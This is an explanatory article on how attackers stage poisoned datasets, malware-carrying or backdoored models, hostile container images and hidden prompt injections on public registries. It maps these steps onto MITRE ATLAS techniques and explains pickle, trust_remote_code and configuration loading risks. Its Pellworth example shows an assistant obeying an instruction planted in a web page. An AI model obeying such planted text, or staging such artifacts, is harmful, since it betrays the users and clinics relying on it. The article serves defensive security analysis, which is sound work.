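# Staging poisoned datasets, malicious models and prompt injections on public registries before an attack on AI systems

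## Registries, artifacts and the stages of an attack

In computer security, staging means putting prepared hostile material where it can later reach a target. Attackers stage material against AI systems by publishing it where developers and their programs fetch things, such as a doctored language model on a model-sharing site, a dataset with some altered rows, an infected software image, or a web page with hidden instructions for any AI assistant that reads it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the practice as "Stage Capabilities". The attacker has not yet interacted with the target at this stage. Harm depends on somebody fetching the material, which is a concern because people who build AI systems fetch a lot of material from public sources.

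### Why developers build on downloads

Most organisations cannot afford the computing power and data needed to train a large language model from scratch. They usually take a model that someone else has published and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing open models, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued that such models let startups, universities and public bodies build AI without training every model from scratch. He said the site had more than 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies, according to PetaPixel's *Nvidia Goes All-In on Open AI Models* (2026). Huang had a $12.93 billion purchase to justify, but counts of how often developers reuse models are consistent with his argument. Developers have published more than 170,000 models derived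 from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news account of Hugging Face's autumn review. Constellation Research, quoting the site's summer review, reports that developers created roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen-based repositories a day through the first seven months of 2026.

An artifact is anything that goes into an AI system or that the system loads, such as a dataset, a model file, a configuration, a container image or a tool for an AI agent. A registry is a service where people publish and download artifacts. A repository is one publisher's project on a registry or code host, including its files and their history.

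### What a model repository contains

A downloaded model is more like a folder than a single file. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) learned in training. A configuration file describes the structure of the network that uses those weights. A tokenizer splits text into the small units that the model processes. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?* also lists code, evaluation results and a description page, called a model card.

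Conversational language models usually also come with a chat template, which contains the logic for joining the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest question into the single text that the model reads. Whoever writes the template can therefore influence everything that reaches the model.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, trace models' need for scripts to a change in how people design networks. Early networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full. Many current models have unusual parts, such as a new way of encoding the position of words, so the publisher has to ship Python code that tells the computer how to apply the weights. Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. A developer writes one line that asks for a model by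 name, and the loading library downloads several files. If the developer has also set an option that permits it, the library runs the publisher's code with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

A developer who checks a model card to find out what data the model was trained on will usually find no answer. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% reported anything about bias and 32% specified a licence. *Learning From the Best* (2026) summarises work by Jones and colleagues, who graded model cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded.

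### How publishing works

Putting a model on Hugging Face takes a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories*, the publisher chooses an owner (themselves or an organisation they belong to), names the repository, makes it public or private, and picks a licence or leaves that field blank. The site then suggests a model card but doesn't require one. The publisher uploads the files through the browser, a command-line program, or git, a version-tracking tool. None of these steps includes a review of the model by Hugging Face staff before it appears.

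The limited checking that takes place is automated. Hugging Face scans repositories for malware, but its documentation still tells users to take care not to run malicious code, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The site also shows findings from two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI's database held 4 million scans covering 1.4 million repositories (Nguyen, Le and Babar, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Siddiq and colleagues think that human review is impractical at this volume and that automated scanning is insufficient. They assume that an attacker needs only an account that can upload a model, or a trusted publisher's stolen login, which allows the attacker to change a repository that people already use.

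Every saved change to a repository is a commit, and the site keeps the full commit history for anyone to inspect. Owners can also create parallel branches and rename, hide or delete a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*. A repository's name points to whatever the owner keeps there now, so two developers who download the same model by name a week apart may receive different files.

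GitHub, the largest host for program code, also runs on git, and people use it for datasets, configurations and agent tools as well as code. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, puts the number of AI-related projects there at over 5 million in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Anyone with an account can start a repository or make a fork, which is a copy of another user's project under their own account. GitHub (2024) also describes issues, where people track bugs and tasks, and pull requests, which propose changes from a branch or fork to the original project. The owner decides whether to merge a pull request. But on a typical public project, anyone can read an issue or pull request as soon as an outsider posts it, so a person can place text inside a project without controlling any of its code.

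Container registries hold container images, which are packed copies of everything a program needs to run: operating-system files, libraries, the program itself and, in AI work, sometimes the model. The image lets the program run in the same environment on a server as on the developer's machine. Most people build an image by adding their own layers to an existing one, called the base image. On Docker Hub, the best-known container registry, anyone with an account can publish images under that account's name. Publishers label versions with tags such as "latest" or "2.1", and they can normally move a tag to a different image at any time.

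All these services let users request something more exact than a name. Git gives each commit a hash, a string of characters computed from the contents, and container registries do the same for each image. Changing one byte changes the hash. Pinning means using the hash to fix a download to one exact version, so that it doesn't include later changes.

### The size of the Hugging Face Hub

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. IlSoftware.it gives a little over 2.26 million for the end of 2025, so the catalogue grew by about two fifths in ten months. According to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), the autumn review also counts a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are applications that run on the site. Publishers created about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year, or some 6,500 a day, which makes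 the absence of human review easier to understand.

The number of datasets is uncertain. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a count of 570,802, retrieved on 1 December 2025, which would mean that the collection has grown by three quarters in under a year. The site's general documentation gives 1.5 million, 50% more than the autumn review. Even the lowest of these counts is too high for people to read every dataset.

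According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. An attacker who uploads a new model under a new name should therefore expect few downloads. The registry's size helps hide a malicious upload, but to reach victims the attacker must either get the upload noticed or gain control of a repository that people already use.

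### Four moments

An attack of this kind has four moments. The adversary prepares an artifact, for instance by adding hostile code to a copy of a popular model. The adversary stages it, which may take no more than an upload. A victim acquires it. Harm follows, when the code runs, or the model gives the answer that the adversary built into it, or an assistant obeys a planted instruction. (ATLAS files staging under a heading called Resource Development and gives the acquisition of a hostile artifact an entry of its own, AI supply chain compromise.)

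In a case from November 2026, a publisher uploaded models containing malware to Hugging Face and added the means to start it days later. A security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than 3 million repositories on the site and reported malware in five "uncensored" models, meaning versions that will answer requests the original would refuse. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives upload dates for two of them, 14 and 16 November. Both files already contained malware, but neither contained anything that would start it. On 26 November the publisher changed the chat template, and after that an application that loaded the new template would start the malware. Someone who downloaded the first model on 20 November would have received a dormant copy, and a scan that day for hostile behaviour rather than hostile contents would have found nothing.

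Twelve days is short. Several things can stretch the interval to months, and most of them need no patience on the attacker's part:

- A company downloads a model when its own project calls for one, which may be long after the upload.
- Other developers may fine-tune the hostile model and publish the result, so that the eventual victim acquires a descendant and never visits the original repository.
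- A backdoored model, one that behaves normally until a chosen input makes it do what the adversary wants, stays harmless in daily use until that input arrives.
- Loading libraries keep local copies. Siddiq and colleagues note that a hostile copy in this cache can run again on later loads without any network connection, and so removing the repository from the registry does not remove the danger from machines that already have it.

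Nguyen and colleagues traced one model along these routes, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads that scanners flag because loading its file can execute code. They found references to it in 449 GitHub repositories, 24 models fine-tuned from it, 82 Spaces that use it, and five repositories that ship it inside container images meant for production. Someone who runs one of those images may not know that it contains the model. The case shows how far a risky model can spread, but the flag does not establish that the publisher meant any harm, and nobody has shown that the model carried an attack.

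The victim can't see the first two moments, preparation and staging, because they happen on other people's computers. The adversary prepares the artifact on their own machine and then stages it by uploading it to a registry, where it looks like any of the thousands of other uploads that day. The victim's firewall and logs first record the attack at acquisition, when an employee or a build script downloads a file from a well-known site. This download looks routine because employees and build scripts make similar ones all day.

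### An invented company

Pellworth, a made-up firm, sells an AI assistant to veterinary clinics. One of its engineers downloads an open language model from Hugging Face and fine-tunes it on a public dataset of veterinary questions and answers from GitHub. She packages the result in a container image, built on a base image from Docker Hub, for the clinics to install. She also gives the assistant web access so that it can look up suppliers' stock and drug recalls. Staged material could enter through the model, the dataset, the base image or the web pages the assistant reads.

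1. **The base model.** Pellworth acquires it once and may use the same copy for a year. The weights could hide a backdoor, and the scripts or the chat template could carry something hostile too.
2. **The dataset.** A poisoned dataset, one that somebody has altered so that models trained on it acquire a chosen fault, does its work during fine-tuning. From then on the fault sits in Pellworth's own weights, and deleting the dataset will not take it out.
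3. **The base image.** Pellworth's build script asks for it by tag and may fetch it afresh when it rebuilds the product. The image that was clean in September may not be the image that arrives in November.
4. **The web pages.** Here the assistant does the acquiring, each time a clinic asks it something. A page may contain an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that a language model reads while working for someone else. Nobody at Pellworth picked the page, and harm can follow within seconds of the reading.

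Pinning would help with the base image but not with the web pages, since the assistant needs them to be current. It would keep later changes out of the model and the dataset, but if the September copy was already hostile, pinning would preserve it. The clinics are in a weaker position than Pellworth. They have one supplier and one image to install, they have never heard of the dataset, and they receive whatever came in at any of the four places.

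## How MITRE ATLAS defines staging and separates it from related steps

If somebody attacked Pellworth through its base model, one investigator might call the upload of the hostile model "preparation" and another might call it "delivery". Anyone counting such uploads across many attacks would struggle to match the two reports. Shared catalogues reduce this problem by giving each step a fixed name and number. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains two of them. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) covers attacks on AI systems.

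MITRE revises ATLAS often. The 2026.07 release rearranged the entries on staging, so older reports may use numbers that no longer exist.

### Tactics, techniques and maturity labels

A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given point, such as getting into a system, running code or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS has 16 tactics and many more techniques, some of which have narrower sub-techniques. The identifiers follow this structure, so AML.TA0003 is a tactic, AML.T0115 is a technique, and AML.T0115.001 is one of its sub-techniques. All start with AML, so the short forms (TA0003, T0115) are enough.

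Staging falls under the tactic Resource Development (TA0003), which covers whatever an attacker makes, buys, steals or sets up to support an operation, including accounts and web domains.

MITRE can file the same technique, meaning what an attacker does, under different tactics, meaning why the attacker does it. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers at Mithril Security changed the weights of a language model, and MITRE filed the change under AI Attack Staging. In a case about exposed container registries, it filed the same technique under Persistence, the tactic of keeping access to a system.

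MITRE also gives each technique one of three maturity labels. The strongest, Realized, means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. Demonstrated means that somebody has made it work in research or a controlled environment, according to insidejob's *Stage Capabilities*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry. Feasible is the weakest label.

These labels seem to depend on which case studies MITRE has collected, as well as on how practical a technique is. ATLAS labels searching pre-print servers for a target's research as Demonstrated but searching journals as only Feasible, although journals are no harder to search. This is probably because the catalogue has a case in which researchers used a pre-print to plan an attack.

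A label also applies to only one step of an attack. ATLAS labels publishing poisoned models as Realized, but taking over a machine with a malicious AI artifact (T0112.001) as only Feasible. The Realized label on publishing is therefore evidence that attackers have uploaded such models, but not that anyone has used one to take over a machine.

### The definition of Stage Capabilities

For MITRE, a capability is anything an attacker plans to use, such as malware, a doctored model or a piece of text. In its definition of Stage Capabilities (T0079), adversaries "upload, install, or otherwise set up capabilities that can be used during targeting". These verbs describe putting something in place, so the step is complete even if nobody downloads it.

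It's reasonable to read MITRE's definition of staging as including malicious uploads aimed at no particular victim. The phrase "during targeting" fits an attacker with a particular victim in mind, but MITRE also names Hugging Face as a place for staging, and someone who uploads an infected model there usually can't know who will download it.

MITRE says attackers may stage material on infrastructure they control, which they may have bought, rented or broken into. They may also use web services such as GitHub, model registries such as Hugging Face, and container registries. Attackers have limited control over these services because the company that runs the site can take down their repository, as Hugging Face did with the PoisonGPT repository after the researchers behind it disclosed what they had done.

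MITRE gives poisoned datasets, malicious models and prompt injections as examples of what attackers stage. It says attackers may use the names of real companies or products, misspell a known name, or take a name that a language model has made up. Staging does not require a deceptive name. For example, MITRE records two infected models on Hugging Face whose publisher did not try to imitate a popular model.

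Most of this wording comes from ATT&CK, whose own *Stage Capabilities* technique (T1608) opens with nearly the same sentences. T1608 gives GitHub and Pastebin, a text-sharing site, as examples of web services. For ATLAS, MITRE replaced Pastebin with model and container registries and added the passage on AI artifacts and their names. T1608 also refers by name to Compromise Infrastructure, the ATT&CK technique for breaking into someone else's server. The ATLAS version, T0079, mentions compromised infrastructure but doesn't name a technique for it, which matters when an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account.

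Unofficial copies of T0079 from spring 2026 differ from the current entry in two ways. The copies on insidejob and PromptRiskDB link it to T1608, but the 2026.07 release does not. The insidejob copy, from April, also labels it Demonstrated, where MITRE now labels it Realized. MITRE's date stamp is little help in dating these changes, because it gives 27 May 2026 as the last modification of T0079, yet the text refers to entries that MITRE created on 31 July.

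### The July 2026 reorganisation

Those new entries belong to a technique called Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115), which covers attackers who create or modify artifacts and publish them "through public or shared distribution channels". It has three sub-techniques:

- **Datasets (T0115.000), Demonstrated.** The attacker may alter the examples, their labels, or the notes and metadata that go with them. The dataset can be new or a changed copy of an honest one.
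- **Models (T0115.001), Realized.** The hostile part may be in the weights, the configuration, the network's structure or code stored in the model file.
- **Agent tools (T0115.002), Realized.** An agent tool is a program, server or written skill that lets an AI agent act. Attackers may publish one on a code host, in a package registry, on a site for sharing tools, or as a service on their own server.

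T0115 appears to replace three older techniques, which covered poisoned datasets (T0019), poisoned models (T0058) and poisoned agent tools (T0104). T0104 is no longer in the list of techniques. The evidence for the other two is a change in MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (T0079), which used to refer readers to "Publish Poisoned Datasets" and "Publish Poisoned Models" but in the 2026.07 version refers them to the first two sub-techniques of T0115 at the same points. MITRE has also relabelled old cases, such as PoisonGPT from July 2023, whose upload is now classed as T0115.001.

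MITRE's sub-technique for models, T0115.001, covers both code-carrying models, which run hostile code on the computer that opens them, and backdoored models, which run no hostile code but cause harm through how they behave. A single real incident involving either kind would be enough to justify the Realized label for both, so the label alone is no evidence that attackers have published backdoored models. Among the catalogue's first 35 case studies, the only hostile models on a registry that came from somebody other than a researcher staging a demonstration were two code-carrying models on Hugging Face.

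MITRE doesn't explain when to use T0079 and when to use T0115. Uploading a poisoned model to Hugging Face fits both descriptions, and neither technique is a sub-technique of the other. In the first 35 cases, MITRE never uses both for the same attack. It uses T0115 where the attacker publishes a dataset or model, and T0079 once, for a prompt injection.

### How MITRE labels the cases

MITRE breaks each case study into numbered steps and assigns every step a technique and a tactic, so the case studies are a good test of these definitions. Of the first 35 (CS0000 to CS0034), one uses T0079 and four use T0115. In at least five others, someone also places material where a victim or a victim's software would find it, but MITRE labels that step differently.

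| What somebody placed, and where | MITRE's label for that step |
|---|---|
| A prompt on a web page for ChatGPT to read (CS0021) | Stage Capabilities (T0079) |
| PoisonGPT, a model with a false fact, on Hugging Face (CS0019) | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) |
| A model with malware, under a fake company account on Hugging Face (CS0027) | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) |
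| Two models with malware on Hugging Face (CS0031) | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) |
| Altered data on lapsed web domains that a dataset points to (CS0025; the researchers only counted requests) | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (T0115.000) |
| A prompt on a web page for Bing Chat to read (CS0020) | Develop Capabilities (T0017) |
| A package under a name that ChatGPT had made up (CS0022) | A separate technique for invented names (T0060) |
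| A package with the same name as a PyTorch component (CS0015) | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.001) |
| A container image with an altered model, in a registry left open to outsiders (CS0028; hypothetical) | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.004) |
| Many variants of one ransomware sample on a virus-sharing site (CS0002) | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.002) |

A search for T0079 alone would find one of these ten, and adding T0115 would bring the total to five. Whether the other five count as staging is a matter of judgement. MITRE's label makes sense in the container case, which concerns a victim's own registry, because an attacker who pushed an image there would already be inside the victim's system. The label is harder to defend in the PyTorch case, where an unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, and developers' machines then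 installed it in place of the real one. MITRE records the upload, which is staging, and the installation, which is acquisition, as a single step under acquisition.

MITRE's labels for the two web-page cases are the hardest to reconcile. In both cases, a researcher hid instructions in a page and waited for a chatbot to read it, but MITRE lists the ChatGPT case under Stage Capabilities and the Bing Chat case under Develop Capabilities. The difference may only reflect when MITRE wrote the cases up, since it published the Bing Chat case in 2023 and didn't create Stage Capabilities (T0079) until April 2025.

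The July reorganisation did not settle where planted prompts belong. MITRE still names prompt injections in T0079, but no sub-technique of T0115 covers an instruction on an ordinary web page. The closest is the one for agent tools, which applies when the instruction is part of the tool. It's unclear whether MITRE regards a planted prompt as an artifact. If it does, T0115 is missing a sub-technique; otherwise, planted prompts belong in T0079, and MITRE is wrong to list prompts among the "AI Artifacts" in that entry.

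Container images have a similar problem, because MITRE names container registries as places for staging in T0079, but T0115 has no sub-technique for images. An analyst could use the sub-technique for models if the image contains a poisoned model, but it wouldn't cover an image in which only the operating-system files are malicious.

An analyst looking for past cases of staging has to search for both numbers and then read the early steps of the remaining cases. The single T0079 case was a researcher's demonstration, so MITRE must have another basis for now calling the technique Realized.

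### Where staging stops and other steps begin

An attacker develops a capability (T0017) by writing hostile code or altering a model, and obtains one (T0016) by getting a tool from somebody else. One fraudster, for example, paid for ProKYC, a program that fakes identity checks. Staging comes afterwards, when the attacker puts the finished material somewhere. Development and staging overlap in MITRE's definitions, because *Develop Capabilities* includes "deploying capabilities" and gives setting up a website with adversarial information as an example, which is what happened in the Bing Chat case. It is more useful to separate the two by whether the material could reach a victim yet. A hostile page is still in development while it's only on the attacker's laptop, and is staged once it's online.

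Acquire Infrastructure (T0008) covers obtaining a place to host the attack material. For example, some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the images. Researchers found that some of the domains on such a list had expired, and bought them. MITRE labels the purchase Acquire Infrastructure. An attacker would then put altered images at those addresses, which MITRE classifies under the dataset sub-technique of T0115.

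An attacker doesn't need to buy anything to use Hugging Face, only to create an account, which ATLAS classifies as Establish Accounts (T0021). In one of the cases in the table, a researcher registered an organisation on Hugging Face under a real company's name. Employees believed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. The researcher then added malware to a model and uploaded it again. MITRE lists four steps between the registration and that upload, which was the first time anything hostile was available to download. A company that notices a fake account early can therefore act before any malicious material is staged.

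The AI Attack Staging tactic (TA0001) causes the most confusion because, despite its name, it doesn't cover uploading malicious material to a public registry. MITRE uses it for work that tailors an attack to an AI system, such as training a stand-in for the target's model, poisoning a model or crafting misleading inputs. In the PoisonGPT case, the researchers first downloaded a clean model, which is Resource Development. They then edited its weights and tested the result, which is AI Attack Staging. Uploading the edited model is Resource Development again, so tactics don't have to occur in a fixed order.

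AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010), which MITRE lists under Initial Access, covers the victim's acquisition of the artifact. User Execution (T0011) follows if the victim opens the artifact and hostile code runs. The two are separate because a downloaded model can sit on a disk for months before anyone loads it. An attack that uses a backdoored model may never involve User Execution, and MITRE doesn't list that technique for PoisonGPT, where the harm would come from false answers.

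The table below applies these labels to four imaginary attacks on Pellworth, one for each place where staged material could enter.

| Route | What happens | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The attacker opens a Hugging Face account under a name close to a known publisher's | Establish Accounts (T0021) | Resource Development |
| | The attacker downloads an honest model | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (T0002.001) | Resource Development |
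| | The attacker hides code in the copy | Manipulate AI Model: Embed Malware (T0018.002) | AI Attack Staging |
| | **The attacker uploads the copy** | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) | Resource Development |
| | Pellworth's engineer downloads it | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.003) | Initial Access |
| | She loads it and the code runs | User Execution (T0011.000) | Execution |
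| Dataset | **The attacker publishes altered veterinary questions on GitHub** | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (T0115.000) | Resource Development |
| | The engineer downloads them | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.002) | Initial Access |
| | She fine-tunes the model on them | Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence |
| Base image | **The attacker pushes a hostile image to Docker Hub** | Stage Capabilities (T0079) | Resource Development |
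| | Pellworth's build script fetches it | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.004) | Initial Access |
| Web page | The attacker writes an instruction for AI assistants | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | Resource Development |
| | **The attacker hides it in a page about drug recalls** | Stage Capabilities (T0079) | Resource Development |
| | Pellworth's assistant opens the page | Drive-by Compromise (T0078) | Initial Access |
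| | The assistant obeys the instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Execution |

The rows in bold are the staging steps. Fine-tuning is listed under Persistence because MITRE uses that tactic for poisoned training data in its own case studies, and because the fault stays in Pellworth's weights.

### Hard cases

In the TrustBastion case of January 2026, attackers used Hugging Face to host malware for Android phones. This fits the first part of MITRE's definition, since the attackers put a capability on a model registry. But the file was ordinary malware, its victims were phone owners, and any other file host would have served. T1608 in ATT&CK therefore describes the case better than T0079 in ATLAS. MITRE similarly suggests treating an agent tool package as a malicious package, not a poisoned tool, if an attacker uses it only to deliver conventional malware. TrustBastion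 is relevant to anyone who runs a registry and has to remove such files, but it doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI systems.

Attackers can also use Hugging Face without putting anything malicious on it. The hacking group APT28's LAMEHUG malware queried a language model hosted there to generate commands. MITRE labels this use of a public service Generate Malicious Commands (T0102).

Researchers noticed that ChatGPT was recommending a package that didn't exist, `huggingface-cli`, so they uploaded an empty package under that name and tracked more than 30,000 downloads. By a strict reading this wasn't staging, because the package was harmless. The test did measure how many people or programs would have fetched a hostile version, which is the hardest part of such an attack to estimate. The PoisonGPT researchers, by contrast, published an altered model that would have misled anyone who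 used it. ATLAS marks each case study as either an incident or an exercise, and anyone counting attacks should keep the two apart. A scanner can't make this distinction, because the code can be identical in both.

If an attacker steals a respected publisher's login and replaces a popular model, the replacement counts as staging, because MITRE's definition covers infrastructure that the attacker has compromised. Stealing the login is a separate, earlier step. MITRE's own practice is less clear. In a case about Ray, software that spreads AI work across many computers, researchers found Hugging Face access tokens on exposed machines. MITRE notes that an attacker could use such tokens to replace the owner's models, and labels this AI Supply Chain Compromise, with no staging step before it. That label makes sense if the victim is the company that owns the tokens and uses the models itself. If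 the victims are other people who download the models, the replacement is staging, and the compromise happens when they download one.

The publisher of the "uncensored" models that Düzgün reported uploaded the malware first and the means to start it later. Both actions fit the words "upload, install, or otherwise set up" in MITRE's definition of staging, so the publisher arguably staged the attack in two parts. A separate technique, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), covers attackers who publish something legitimate, wait for people to adopt it and then push a malicious update. It fits these models poorly because the first version already contained malware.

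Staging is complete once the attacker uploads the artifact, so a malicious model that nobody has downloaded still counts. AI Supply Chain Compromise has not yet happened, because the model has not entered anyone's system. MITRE's case studies blur this distinction because they often include later steps that would happen only if someone used the artifact. For the two infected models on Hugging Face, MITRE lists both supply chain compromise and execution, but it describes what would happen to a user who relied on the site or loaded the model, and it names no such user. Those labels therefore don't establish that the models had any victims.

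## Models and container images that run hostile code

Loading a published model can run code, because the model often includes instructions as well as numbers. Publishers need these instructions to rebuild a complicated network on the user's machine, but a malicious publisher can use the same mechanism to run any code they like.

Hostile code in a model runs with the permissions of the account that loads the model. If Pellworth's engineer loads one on her laptop, the code can read her files, use her network connection and copy any access keys stored there. On a training server, the code runs under the account used for the training job, which may have access to the data of every clinic.

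In the ATLAS exercise with the fake company account on Hugging Face, the malware opened a remote connection when the model loaded. MITRE records that the researcher then searched the machine's settings and notebooks for access keys. The model still worked normally, so its user had little reason to suspect anything.

An attacker often doesn't need a bug to make a model run hostile code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) reviewed the ways that the makers of five popular machine-learning frameworks recommend saving a model. Every framework had at least one format that can run arbitrary code by design.

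### Model files that call functions

A model in use is stored in the computer's memory as a set of linked objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of numbers. Serialization turns those objects into a file, and deserialization rebuilds them from the file. Python's built-in tool for both is pickle.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader runs in sequence to rebuild the original objects. Some objects can't be rebuilt from plain values such as numbers and lists alone. An array, for instance, needs a function that reserves memory and sets the array's shape. Pickle therefore has an instruction that looks up a function by name and calls it, and programmers can use a `__reduce__` method to specify which function their own objects need.

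Ordinary pickle loading does not restrict which functions a file can make the loader call. An attacker can name a function that starts another program, and the loader will call it just as it would call one that builds an array.

The attacker's function runs when the user loads the file, before they query the model. It has the same permissions as the user's Python program.

Attackers have uploaded models that run hostile code to Hugging Face. In 2024 the security company JFrog publicised models there that gave an outsider a connection to any machine that loaded them. In 2025 another, ReversingLabs, found two more. According to MITRE, both contained a reverse shell, a program that connects out from the victim's machine and lets the person at the other end run commands on it. The files were also damaged, apparently on purpose, so that loading them ended in an error after the hostile code had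 run. A user who saw the error might have assumed that nothing had happened. Hugging Face's scanner missed both models, and the company has since removed them and changed the scanner.

### Python code from the repository

Some publishers put the code for an unusual network in separate Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's main loading library, has an option called `trust_remote_code` that lets this code run. When a developer sets it to true, the library imports the files it needs, and importing a Python file runs it with the developer's permissions.

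PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub projects, works in a similar way. When a developer asks for a model, the library fetches a script called `hubconf.py` from the project and runs it.

Many legitimate models need this permission, so needing it is weak evidence that a model is hostile. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration. Their sample code for loading the model sets the trust option. An attacker can also copy a legitimate model that already needs custom code, change the code and publish the result as an improved version. Users who know the original would expect to turn the option on.

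A developer can review a Python script more easily than a pickle file before running it. But her review covers only the version she read, so she also needs to pin that revision, which keeps both the code and the weights from changing.

Siddiq and colleagues analysed more than 600 online discussions about the option and found that many developers wrongly thought it only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, believing that choosing a revision also turned on trust, or the reverse.

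Developers who understood the risk sometimes avoided the option by copying a repository and editing the files themselves. This gives them control over later changes, but they have to maintain the code. Some benchmark leaderboards forbid the option, and some commercial hosting services restrict it.

### Configuration files that point to something else

A configuration file is normally plain data and can't run by itself. The risk comes from software that acts on its values. If a library treats a value as a file path and opens whatever is there, the author of the configuration chooses what the library opens.

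Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, describe three kinds of operation that a configuration can trigger:

- **File operations.** A value gives a path on the user's computer, and software reads or writes the file there. This could expose private data or load a harmful file.
- **Website operations.** Some older configurations contain web addresses for downloading weights. A visit reveals the user's IP address, and the download itself may be hostile.
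- **Repository operations.** A value names another repository, and the library fetches files from it. A setting called `_name_or_path` is a common example.

These operations can load pickle files. Ding and colleagues point out that one official part of Transformers, for models that look up documents before answering, contains a command to do so. An attacker could combine this command with a hostile configuration. When a user loaded what looked like an ordinary model, the trusted library would then open a pickle file chosen by the attacker, with the user's permissions. If that file were in a second repository, checking the first one for malware would not find it.

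Chat templates carry a related risk. In the "uncensored" models of November 2026, a changed template could start malware that was already there.

### Commands on the model card

A model card usually includes sample code, and most users start by copying it. An attacker can therefore upload a hostile script with the model and use the card to tell users that they need to run it first. The attacker could also publish a package elsewhere and tell users to install it.

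A script that a user launches by pasting a command into a terminal runs with that user's permissions. If the user approves a request for administrator rights, the script gets those too. A safe file format offers no protection because the script can run before the user loads any model.

If the sample code includes `trust_remote_code=True`, someone who copies it turns the option on, perhaps without noticing. As of October 2025, Hugging Face displayed a banner on models that need the option, but Siddiq and colleagues found no warning next to the sample code.

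Automated tools mostly don't check this route. Ding and colleagues' scanner, ConfigScan, does take the model card into account. It uses a language model to identify the project's purpose and to check whether the card's code opens unknown network connections or accesses local files. The scanner uses the results to interpret the configuration, so it doesn't test model cards in their own right. The studies of 2025 and 2026 discussed here don't count how many cards include instructions to run a script, or how many of those scripts are hostile.

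### What weights-only formats remove and leave

The simplest way to stop a model file from running code is to store only numbers in it, as Hugging Face's Safetensors format does. The file starts with a short list of its arrays' names, sizes and positions, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies the numbers into memory.

PyTorch, the framework behind many language models, has a weights-only setting that still reads pickle files. With this setting on, the loader accepts only arrays and simple values and blocks the import of anything else.

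Digregorio and colleagues compare formats by whether a file is self-contained, meaning that it holds everything needed to rebuild the model. Self-contained files are convenient, but their format must be able to describe the model's structure as well as its weights. The table below summarises their review, which covers only the formats recommended in the frameworks' own documentation and so leaves out safetensors.

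| Format | What the file contains | Can it run the publisher's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle (PyTorch, scikit-learn, XGBoost) | Instructions for rebuilding whole objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, and weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive, safe mode off | A description of the layers, sometimes with Python code inside | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive, safe mode on | The same | The loader blocks untrusted code, but researchers have found ways around it |
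| PyTorch, weights-only setting | Arrays and simple values | The loader restricts it, and the user must supply the model's structure |
| ONNX | A graph of operations from a fixed list, and weights | The format restricts which operations the model can use |
| XGBoost's JSON format | Decision trees stored as data | No |

XGBoost can store its models as plain data because they all have the same basic structure. Neural networks vary much more, so a file that contains only weights is useless until other software supplies the structure. The loading library already includes that software for standard networks, but an unusual one may require the publisher's Python files, and the user must then decide whether to trust remote code. A repository with safe weights can still contain a hostile script.

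Weights-only formats don't make a model's answers trustworthy, because a backdoored model stored in safetensors will load safely and still misbehave. If a repository offers the same weights as both safetensors and pickle, the user benefits only if the library loads the safetensors copy.

Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, shows how hard it is to make a format both self-contained and safe. A Keras archive describes the network in JSON, a plain-text data format, but developers can add a Lambda layer containing their own Python code. Safe mode, on by default, blocks these layers unless the user decides to trust them.

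Digregorio and colleagues tested loaders that are advertised as secure and can still restore complete models. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Some of these became the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. The researchers conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading, because turning data into working objects always involves decisions that an attacker can exploit.

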